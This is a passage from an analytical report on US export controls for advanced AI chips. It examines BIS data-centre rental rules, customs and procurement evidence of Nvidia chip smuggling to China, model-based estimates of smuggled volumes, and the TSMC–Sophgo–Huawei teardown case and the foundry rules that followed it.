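BIS has a reasonable case, though. The older advice can be consistent with the 2023 test, because the advice concerned the service a data centre provides and the test concerns the shipment of chips to it. Indosat's rental to INF may not have been an export, but Aivres sold hardware to Indosat, and BIS can fairly ask whom that hardware was for. INF had reportedly agreed to rent the servers before Indosat bought them, so the example fits BIS's argument very well. The new section would also still add something on this reading, because a Chinese company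 could rent 40% of a huge data centre without being its main user.

The 50% test is hard to apply to past deals, even if BIS is right about the law. Suppose INF used all 32 racks, and Indosat had another 68 of the same type in the same building. INF would have used 32% of the building's computing power but 100% of its own hall's. The result depends on whether the "data centre" is the hall or the building.

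The wording of the old rules allows BIS's interpretation, but that interpretation is a poor guide to what companies could have known when they signed these contracts. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the old rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. Past rentals therefore shouldn't be counted as known violations, but they can't all be counted as lawful either, because BIS has told companies that breached the rules as it interprets them to report themselves.

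The new section could face its own legal challenge. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law lets BIS regulate every part of the rental service. BIS relies on treating a change of use as a transfer, but an opponent could argue that nothing is transferred when an operator keeps a chip in the same rack and only takes on a new customer.

### A customer behind several resellers

Suppose the rule survives and Cedar wants to use 1,200 H100s, which total 19 million TPP, well over the limit. Cedar rents them through three resellers that it doesn't own, each providing 400 chips, or 6.3 million TPP.

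| Arrangement | What the operators know | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre; resellers name Cedar | Cedar has access to 19 million TPP | Yes |
| One data centre; resellers conceal Cedar | Three customers without Chinese owners | Only if the supplier or operator has reason to know about Cedar |
| Three unconnected data centres; resellers name Cedar | Each knows about 6.3 million TPP | Not under section 744.24 |
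| Three linked data centres; resellers name Cedar | Each knows about its own 6.3 million TPP, and perhaps about the link | Yes, if the supplier or operator knows about the link and the total |

The rule works well when the resellers are honest and share a data centre, because the operator can add up Cedar's use. If they conceal Cedar, ownership checks won't reveal it, since Cedar doesn't own the resellers, so the operator has to ask each reseller whom it serves. BIS treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign, but if the reseller gives a false name, the operator may have nothing to check it against. Every later document repeats the reseller's answer, so this is another case of correlated errors.

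Spreading the work over unconnected data centres keeps each one below the limit, even if everyone is honest, but it makes the computing less useful. The chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, and data centres that share such a job would probably count as linked even if they are far apart, because BIS includes digital links as well as physical ones. Cedar could still use the separate sites for smaller, independent jobs.

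The operators and their suppliers may not know that the sites are linked if the customer's own software connects them. BIS expects a supplier to collect the data centre's customer checks and hand them over on request, so Cedar's total could be split across three companies' files. Someone at BIS would have to request all three and notice the same name. *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, describes layers of intermediaries between Chinese users and American chip companies as typical, so this case isn't unusual.

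Evidence from outside the resellers' files could help show that they share a customer. Payments from Cedar to all three would suggest this, as would logins from the same office in Shenzhen or Infrawatch-style network evidence. None of these alone would show how much computing Cedar had used, but an investigator could then ask the data centres for usage records and add them up.

Malaysia has begun to enforce parts of the US policy. It has told operators that use chips of five nanometres and below to follow the BIS rule, and it wants Nvidia to share its customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). It has also told operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six other companies blacklisted with it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Operators can easily follow an instruction about seven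 named companies, but it is much harder to apply one to a customer whose name never appears in the contract.

Critics of the new rule can argue that it may encourage smuggling by closing a lawful alternative. National Law Review asks why anyone would divert chips to China if they could apparently sell the computing power there lawfully. But lawful rental didn't prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre was one it had legally shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte hasn't named the customer, and it isn't publicly known who moved the rack. The rack probably left Malaysia while most of the industry still thought that a Chinese company could rent the same type of chip there without a licence.

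## Customs, procurement and sales records, and estimates of the total

Gigabyte connected the rack in Shanghai to one of its own sales. Outside researchers usually can't do this because they have no serial numbers or sales files. They instead use customs records, Chinese government contracts and company accounts, and estimate how much those records miss.

### What a customs record reveals

Data firms obtain records of individual shipments from some countries' customs services and sell them. A typical record lists the exporter, the consignee (recipient), a customs code, a description, a quantity and a declared value.

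Customs codes alone are little help in finding AI chips. Most countries use the Harmonized System, whose first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. Code 8471.50 covers computer processing units, so an ordinary office server and a server with eight H100s can share it. An analyst therefore looks for a model name in the description, or divides the value by the quantity to get a price per unit. Suppose two shipments of 100 "graphics cards" have the same code. One is declared at $40,000, or $400 a card, which fits gaming cards. The other is declared at $2.5 million, or $25,000 a card, which suggests AI chips. But the exporter supplies both the description and the value, and can falsify them.

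The consignee's address helps show whether the shipment needed a US licence. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an analyst who finds A100s going from Vietnam to Hong Kong doesn't have to prove that they crossed to the mainland. But the record usually doesn't show whether the exporter had a licence, and the consignee may be a trading company buying for someone else.

All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) uses such records to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. Etron Vietnam Technologies sent eight A100s to ELB International in Hong Kong in July 2024 and another 16 in October. An electronics trade association links Etron Vietnam to the website of a Chinese company, Etron Global. That link is a reason to investigate who owns Etron Vietnam, but it doesn't establish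 ownership.

Searching customs records by product name mostly catches exporters who described their goods accurately. The 72 servers that Malaysian officers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport had been described as "computer components", so a search for "H100" would have missed them.

### Fifty shipments to Hong Kong and China

C4ADS used the same approach on a larger scale. It identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

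Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that, according to the full study, the shipments contained A100s, H100s and chips from the AD102 series, which Nvidia also uses in gaming cards. Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New and ELB International, were the dominant recipients. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round numbers. These problems cast doubt on both the paperwork and the $13.4 million figure.

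ELB also appears in the All Eyes on Wagner records. The two investigations may have used the same customs data, so the second may not independently confirm the first, and adding their totals could count the same chips twice.

Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If that day is part of the $13.4 million recorded over three years, it makes up 65% of the total. Tom's Hardware suggests that the company was hurrying to beat the controls of April 2025. Those controls covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but exporters already needed a licence to send A100s and H100s there. One guess is that Profit New expected demand for the better chips to rise once the H20 was unavailable.

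Chips can also cross several borders for innocent reasons. Manufacturers send them abroad for testing, and Vietnam has testing facilities. To rule this out, an analyst would have to check whether the Hong Kong company was involved in testing or repair, and whether the chips later came back.

Tom's Hardware gets the "billions" in its headline by counting Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports as chips that reached China, a claim C4ADS doesn't make in its summary. These shipments and the university purchases that C4ADS found are together worth about $15 million.

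National trade statistics cover far more of the trade but don't identify buyers. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, including almost $2 billion in March. That was nearly as much as in all of 2024. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* says that Malaysia's imports of advanced GPUs rose by over 3,400% in early 2025. That would put imports at more than 35 times their earlier level, while Taiwan's exports to Malaysia were about four times their quarterly average for 2024. The two sources may have used different product codes or starting dates.

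Both figures show that chips arrived in Malaysia, but neither shows that any left. Companies were building data centres there, and many were hurrying to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. To infer diversion from the surge, an analyst would also need to know how many chips the data centres had installed, and Malaysia has no register of installed chips.

### Restricted chips in university contracts

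Chinese public institutions publish many of their tenders and contracts, so researchers can also look for chips in buyers' records. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million) in contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often sold the chips, which were often part of large orders for many kinds of equipment.

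In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. The supplier, a subsidiary of a state-linked technology group, wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor.

A contract is good evidence that an institution agreed to buy a particular product, because the institution had no obvious reason to make up the product's model name, but it is weaker evidence that the product arrived. One of C4ADS's examples, an order from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards, was still a tender with no winning supplier. If those 12 chips are among the 56, the number under contract falls to 44.

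A chip described as "restricted" may also have entered China legally. Chinese companies could legally import A100s until October 2022 and A800s until October 2023, so an institution that bought one in 2025 may have bought old stock. CNAS makes this point about early reports of A100 smuggling. An H100 is stronger evidence of smuggling. Nvidia launched it in March 2023, when the controls were already in force, so any H100 in China must have arrived under a licence or in breach of the rules.

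BIS can now license some exports of the newer H200 to China, so finding one there doesn't prove smuggling, and investigators also need to know who bought it. BIS would normally refuse a licence for Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has been on the Entity List since 2001. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China* summarises a Reuters investigation, which found that the university bought two H200s from a Chinese company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The purchase record doesn't show where the company got the chips. They may have entered China illegally, or someone may have imported them under a licence and then resold them to a buyer the licence didn't cover.

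Counting purchases leaves out rented chips. The same university signed five contracts with Chinese companies for computing capacity. Two of them each provided a server with eight H200s for seven months, at about 441,000 yuan per contract. Buying eight H200s at the price the university paid in October would have cost about 3.5 million yuan, roughly eight times as much. Adding up rental contracts could count the same chips more than once, since a provider can rent one server to several customers in turn.

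Reuters based its findings on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. CNN found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). The two investigations may have covered some of the same purchases. Both are good evidence that blacklisted institutions can get these chips, but the quantities in the published examples are small.

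Records that identify suppliers are weaker evidence than records that identify chips. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's partner directory with Chinese procurement records. It found that at least 23 of Nvidia's partners in China had won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked organisations on the Entity List. The records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products, or that the partners delivered the goods. Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network and that members don't necessarily receive its products.

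### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Company accounts cover almost all of Nvidia's sales, but the billing locations they list can differ from where the chips are shipped. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18.1%, of Nvidia's revenue, according to Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site. Nvidia says that customers mainly use Singapore for centralised invoicing and that shipments there made up less than 2% of its revenue.

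Nvidia's total revenue was about $130.5 billion, so 2% is about $2.6 billion. At least

$23.7 billion − $2.6 billion = $21.1 billion

of the sales billed to Singapore therefore went elsewhere. A multinational company might have its purchasing office in Singapore, order servers from a factory in Taiwan and install them in the United States. The invoice would show Singapore even though the servers never went there. A smuggler's invoice could look the same, so the size of the gap is no guide to how many chips someone diverted.

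CNAS made this mistake in its 2025 paper when it described the 18% as exports to Singapore. It argued that Singapore and its neighbours had too few AI companies to need so many chips, and concluded that a reasonable share was really going to China. Nvidia's account of its shipments removes most of the basis for that argument. The error doesn't affect the paper's estimate of total smuggling, which doesn't depend on the Singapore figure.

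In the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing location. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) describes this as a change from shipping destination, repeating the old confusion between billing location and shipping destination.

The new method gives a much higher figure for China. Voronoi lists China at $17.1 billion for fiscal 2025 by billing location, while the recalculated figure in the filing reproduced by edgar.tools is $25.0 billion. These figures imply that customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought at least $7.9 billion of products that Nvidia had billed to other places. Some of these sales may deserve investigation, but a Chinese server maker can sell its machines worldwide, and Nvidia could still legally sell some chips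 to China at the time.

The accounts no longer list Singapore separately. This removes a figure that many people misread, but it also makes it harder to see how much business goes through purchasing offices in Singapore.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody records

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. These figures come from a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeatedly picks random values for the uncertain inputs and calculates a total each time to produce a range of results.

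The main part of the model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists and CNAS's own searches had found around 70 sellers, so the model allows for 38 to 150. It assumes that each sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric mean, the square root of the low figure times the high one, gives a rough midpoint for ranges this wide. It comes to about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips a year:

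75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000.

This is close to the published median. The model also includes possible smuggling through real cloud companies that act as fronts. One to ten such companies might each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. CNAS gave only a 20% chance that smugglers used this method alongside the smaller sellers.

The result depends heavily on sales per seller. CNAS calculated from news reports that the average was about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of its own range. With 70 sellers, that would give

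70 × 200 = 14,000,

a tenth of the median. CNAS used a higher range because journalists had reported single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and a few very large sellers can account for most of a market. That is reasonable, but CNAS also acknowledges that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders. The public evidence doesn't show how many of the 70 sellers operate on that scale.

CNAS also counted advertisements. It found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese websites. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards. Applied to every listing, those averages give

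57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400.

CNAS rounds this to 100,000 but calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and two sellers can advertise the same stock when both expect to buy it from the same supplier.

In 2023, the same authors gave a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. CNAS (2023) described the likely scale as thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. The new median is about 11 times the earlier median of 12,500, mainly because journalists had since reported much larger deals.

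### Epoch's estimate for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, published a newer model in April 2026. *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer B200 counts as more than one H100 in this measure. The median estimate for the number of actual chips is 466,000.

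Epoch built two estimates of the same quantity. The one based on diversion starts with allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this total because some allegations may be false or some chips may not have reached China, then scales it up for cases nobody has discovered. In outline,

total = (alleged amount × share that holds up) ÷ share of smuggling detected.

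Suppose, for illustration, that 160,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions. The total is 640,000 if investigators and journalists have detected 25% of all smuggling, 1.6 million if they have detected 10%, and 200,000 if they have detected 80%. The total can therefore vary by a factor of eight depending on the detection rate, which nobody has measured for AI chips. Epoch's median detection rate of about 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives the range as 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%, which would raise the lowest total in this illustration from 200,000 to about 267,000.

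The alleged amount is also uncertain. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000, or 89%. Epoch based the Megaspeed figure on the gap between the company's reported imports and the chips Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Because that gap may have innocent explanations, Epoch's range for Megaspeed starts at zero. For Super Micro, Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China. It ties only one entry to a plea agreement, Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, which make up less than 1% of the total.

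Epoch also includes about 15,600 chips from the Singapore fraud case, where even convictions might not establish that any server reached China.

The other estimate starts from sales inside China. Like CNAS, Epoch multiplies sellers by sales, but it raises the upper limit on sales per seller for April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that the Financial Times reviewed contracts from around that time for shipments worth more than $1 billion. Epoch converts this into about 24,000 chips, assuming a little over half were B200s. DIGITIMES prices a rack with eight B200s at $420,000 to $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 to 19,000 B200s, so Epoch's larger number is plausible if the other chips were cheaper.

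The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale method gives 700,000. Their rough agreement only modestly supports either estimate, because the resale method takes its ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS, and both methods use some of the same news reports. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, also starts from the CNAS figure.

| Estimate, in chips | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
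|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) |
| Epoch | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) |

The brackets give Epoch's 90% intervals. If the CNAS figure for sales per seller is much too high, all three estimates are probably too high, although Epoch's would be somewhat less affected because it also uses criminal cases.

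Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. CNAS had estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Neither model includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the 2,304 chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta aren't in either total.

### How 56 chips can fit either total

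C4ADS found 56 chips in about six months of contracts. This is a minimum, provided the contracts are genuine and the suppliers delivered, because it counts only purchases named in documents. Epoch's model estimates the whole trade, including sales that left no public record, and implies that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in half of 2025.

Suppose 140,000 smuggled chips entered China in those six months, and 2% went to institutions that publish their contracts. A fifth of those contracts named the chip, and researchers found a tenth of them. The number they would find is

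140,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 56.

The same 56 chips could also come from a tiny trade. If only 1,400 chips entered, 20% went to such institutions, 40% of the contracts named the chip and researchers found half of them, then

1,400 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 56.

These shares are invented, but they show why the C4ADS count is consistent with Epoch's estimate without being evidence for it. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it covered a short period and counted only chips named in the documents. That is very likely right, but its records don't show how large the undercount is.

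The customs figure has the same limitation. Epoch's case list uses a price of about $25,000 per H100, before any black-market markup. At that price, $13.4 million would buy 536 chips, and more if many were A100s or gaming cards. Even several times that number would be a small fraction of the modelled total. Smugglers would have had to move the rest under false descriptions, by other routes or through countries whose customs data researchers can't buy.

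More documents would help most if they let researchers estimate what share of the chips reaching China appears in a given type of record. For example, researchers could take a batch of chips that a court found had reached China and check how many appear in customs data or public contracts. If almost none did, a large hidden trade would be more plausible.

### Nvidia's objections

DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no concrete evidence of chip resales. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, had told lawmakers the opposite in 2025: "It's happening. It's a fact." Hsu's guilty plea later that year and the rack in Shanghai support Kessler's claim that smuggling happens, but they don't show how much there is.

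CNAS suggests why detailed evidence might be scarce even if smuggling is common. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia when CNAS was writing, and researchers who gather evidence inside China risk retaliation against themselves or their sources. These are good reasons not to treat missing evidence as proof that smuggling is rare, but they don't justify any particular total. CNAS presents its figure as an extrapolation from known cases.

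Nvidia also argues that building data centres from smuggled products is inefficient, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025). If this deters large buyers, the models' very large sales per seller become less likely. CNAS cites some evidence against Nvidia's argument. News reports from 2024 suggested that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. By 2025 the markup on B200 racks was about 50%, but DIGITIMES reports that Chinese vendors were also offering testing and after-sales support. Buyers who paid that much apparently thought the chips were worth it, although a high price can also reflect limited supply.

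Nvidia told The Wire China that China has "millions of domestic chips", more than enough for every military use. That claim is relevant to how much harm smuggled chips could do, but it is little help in estimating how many arrived. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. That suggests strong demand for American chips, but it can't be used to count the buyers who turned to smugglers, because some of the other 20 models used chips that their developers had bought legally.

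None of these objections addresses the detection rate or the sales per seller, which affect the estimates most. Nvidia and the server makers could test part of Epoch's model by checking the serial numbers in their records of the Super Micro and Megaspeed sales against chips that investigators can locate. This would replace the model's assumptions about its two largest cases with a count, but the number of undiscovered schemes would still be a guess.

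## Chips taken apart: TSMC-made parts in Huawei processors

In 2024, engineers took apart an AI processor from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, and found that TSMC had made part of it. US rules barred TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, from supplying Huawei without a licence. This was evidence that oversight had failed at the factory, before the sales and shipments recorded in contracts and customs files.

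### From the processor to Sophgo

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, but since 2020 it has needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei, because Huawei is on the Entity List and TSMC's factories use American tools. Press reports had therefore named SMIC, a Chinese foundry, as the maker of a later model, the 910B.

TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, carried out a *teardown*, taking a product apart to identify its components. It found a chip made by TSMC in at least one Huawei 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TechInsights hadn't published its report, and Bloomberg relied on unnamed people who knew about the teardown.

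TSMC and Huawei both denied working together in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* noted that TSMC could have made the chips before the restrictions began. It also cited a Reuters report that TSMC alerted the US government only after TechInsights' finding, which suggests that TSMC's own checks hadn't caught the problem.

Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B, and that TSMC suspended shipments to the company. Unnamed sources cited by TechSpot allege that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as its own order. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

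Sophgo is a working design firm allied with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining hardware, so Notebookcheck's description of the intermediary as a shell company doesn't fit it. The reports allege that Sophgo acted for Huawei, not that Huawei owned it, so a share register might not have exposed the arrangement.

### What the foundry could see

TSMC had a design, an order and a customer that wasn't on the Entity List at the time. A foundry can't tell from a design who developed it or who will use the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The Bureau of Industry and Security says contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing confidential parts of a design file. Even with the whole file, a foundry can struggle to work out how powerful the chip will be.

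Packaging makes this harder. A foundry produces *dies*, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and another company may then combine several dies and some memory in one package. BIS estimates the number of transistors on a die by multiplying its area by the number that the manufacturing process fits into each square millimetre. Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, and a customer orders dies of 300 square millimetres:

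90 million × 300 = 27 billion.

Two of these dies in one package have 54 billion transistors. Before 2025, BIS guidance treated more than 50 billion transistors combined with *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that AI processors use, as a warning sign. A foundry that delivered bare dies would see only 27 billion on each. BIS also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could be powerful enough to fall under the controls.

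TSMC had some reasons to be suspicious. Tom's Hardware argues that TSMC should have been alarmed when a die with tens of billions of transistors, which is expensive to develop, came from a little-known company tied to a maker of bitcoin hardware. Sophgo's chip also reportedly resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. It is unclear how obvious the resemblance was, because Tom's Hardware had earlier reported, from photographs of the dies, that the 910B's die was considerably larger than the 910's.

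The die was easier to trace after the teardown because few foundries could have made it and TSMC had the order on file. But the small number of advanced foundries, which makes chips look easy to govern, didn't help TSMC learn whom Sophgo was working for.

### What a teardown can prove

To identify a die's maker, engineers open the package, photograph the circuits and measure their smallest features. Foundries build transistors and wiring in slightly different ways, so an expert with samples from each can usually tell them apart. Cruder evidence, such as die size, can mislead. The earlier article assumed SMIC made the 910B and suggested its die was larger because SMIC's process packed transistors less densely or because Huawei had changed the design.

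A teardown doesn't show who ordered the die, who carried it to Huawei or whether anyone lied. Reuters said in October 2024 that it couldn't determine how the chip had reached Huawei's product. The claim that it came through Sophgo is based on its match with Sophgo's order, but even if the match is perfect, someone else could have bought or taken Sophgo's chips. Showing intent would require messages, payments or testimony.

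Examining one processor also reveals little about the others, since Huawei could have used dies from both TSMC and SMIC. But TSMC's response supports TechInsights' finding. The company had its own production records and a strong commercial reason to dispute the match, yet it stopped supplying Sophgo.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had analysed a newer processor, the Ascend 910C. Strom, in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*, reports that TechInsights again found parts from TSMC, as well as from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had already analysed. If so, Huawei may have been using up old stock, which would explain the finding without a second leak. But a die of the same design made after October 2024 could look identical, so the teardown can't rule out a second leak.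 Delivery records, or a reliable production date on the die, would be better evidence.

The Korean parts included memory, for which the maker's name is even less informative. The US began controlling certain high-bandwidth memory only in December 2024, and Huawei could have obtained older stock through companies that bought it lawfully.

### Two or three million dies, and an open inquiry

PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* gives both published estimates. One is that Huawei obtained more than 2 million AI chips from TSMC. The other is that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, most of which probably went to Huawei. Neither estimate appears to come from TSMC's records. Both probably count dies, and a processor can contain more than one. If each processor used two, 3 million dies would make at most 1.5 million processors,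 and fewer if some failed during packaging.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle it (The Japan Times, 2025). TSMC could be penalized even if a customer deceived it, because sellers are strictly liable for unlicensed exports. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) notes that the maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions. A $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million, or at least about $170 a die for 3 million dies and $250 a die for 2 million. An analyst who searched customs data for goods priced like an H100, at about $25,000 each, would miss dies at those prices.

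Notebookcheck states that TSMC "got fined $1 billion", which is almost certainly wrong. In February 2026 BIS described its $252 million penalty against Applied Materials as its second-highest ever in a stand-alone case, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. BIS had fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for supplying Huawei. If TSMC had paid $1 billion by then, the Applied Materials penalty would have ranked third at best.

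The Bureau of Industry and Security continued to pursue other companies that supplied Huawei. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, the bureau announced. But no charge or settlement involving TSMC appears to have become public by early December 2026, more than two years after the teardown. Investigators may lack proof, or the government may not want to punish a company that American chip designers depend on.

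### Presumed restricted

In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and changed the foundry rules. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) reports that, alongside the new rule, BIS listed 16 companies for helping China develop advanced chips that could support weapons and surveillance. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore.

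The new rule no longer lets foundries rely on a customer's word about a chip's performance. It covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything more advanced. A foundry or packaging company must presume that such a chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The January 2025 version gave it three ways to overcome this presumption:

- The designer is *approved*, meaning that US officials have vetted it, or *authorised*. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country on one of two BIS lists of trusted partners, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
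- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. From 2027 the limit rises for packages without high-bandwidth memory.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and gives the same confirmation.

BIS chose these measures because they are easier to check than performance. A foundry knows which process it used, and whoever packages the chip knows how many dies it contains. Sophgo could not have been authorised because it is Chinese. If it had wanted bare dies to send to a packager in China, nobody could have given the required confirmation, and TSMC would have needed a licence.

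For authorised designers, the foundry also completes a vetting form and reports to BIS every quarter. The form's questions include whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. They could expose a careless shell company, but an established design firm with engineers and other customers could probably pass the vetting.

### The designer's parent

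The January 2025 rule still let a Chinese company order an advanced chip without an individual licence if a trusted company packaged it and the finished package was small enough. According to trend.at's *TSMC setzt Aufträge für China-Chips aus* (2026), the November 2026 rule closes this gap.

Since 19 November 2026, the two packaging routes have been unavailable if the designer or its ultimate parent is in any of three groups of countries that BIS considers risky, which include China. The same applies to Singapore and the other four newly controlled countries. National Law Review stresses that foundries have to check the designer's location and its parent's location separately. A designer that fails either check generally has to be approved or authorised, but Chinese-owned companies cannot get either status.

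Suppose four companies without approved status each order a chip with 20 billion transistors, which TSMC makes on an advanced process and packages in Taiwan. One is Alder, the fictional Singapore company owned by Cedar in Shenzhen.

| Designer | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A company in China | TSMC's confirmation was enough | Needs a licence |
| Alder, if TSMC knows about Cedar | TSMC's confirmation was enough | Needs a licence |
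| A Singapore company with local owners | TSMC's confirmation was enough | Needs approved status or a licence |
| A German company whose Chinese parent TSMC hasn't discovered | Wrongly treated as authorised | Wrongly treated as authorised |

The change would have made an order like Sophgo's much easier to stop. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so TSMC would have needed a licence even if it knew nothing about a link to Huawei. But the German company in the last row shows that a hidden parent can still defeat the rule. So can a designer with no Chinese owner that secretly works for a Chinese client, because the parent check would correctly find no Chinese parent.

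Foundries can sometimes find such customers themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC ended its relationship with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, in early 2025 after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible export violations. TSMC's decision doesn't prove that PowerAIR broke the rules.

The November rule also fixes a weakness in the old one. The presumption had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS never enforced, so it was less clear what the presumption required when a chip was going to a country with no licence requirement of its own. The new rule requires a licence for a restricted data-centre chip going to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

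### Lawful designers caught by the rule

Within a day, TSMC halted some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences, which leaves Chinese designers mostly with older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources, but TSMC said it would comply with the rule where it applied.

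Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held several shipments to non-Chinese as well as Chinese designers while it reviewed them. A source told Nikkei that the new BIS chip rule affects chips for smartphones and self-driving cars and would hurt many Asian start-ups. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC hadn't confirmed the pause, and the number of shipments and length of the delay aren't public.

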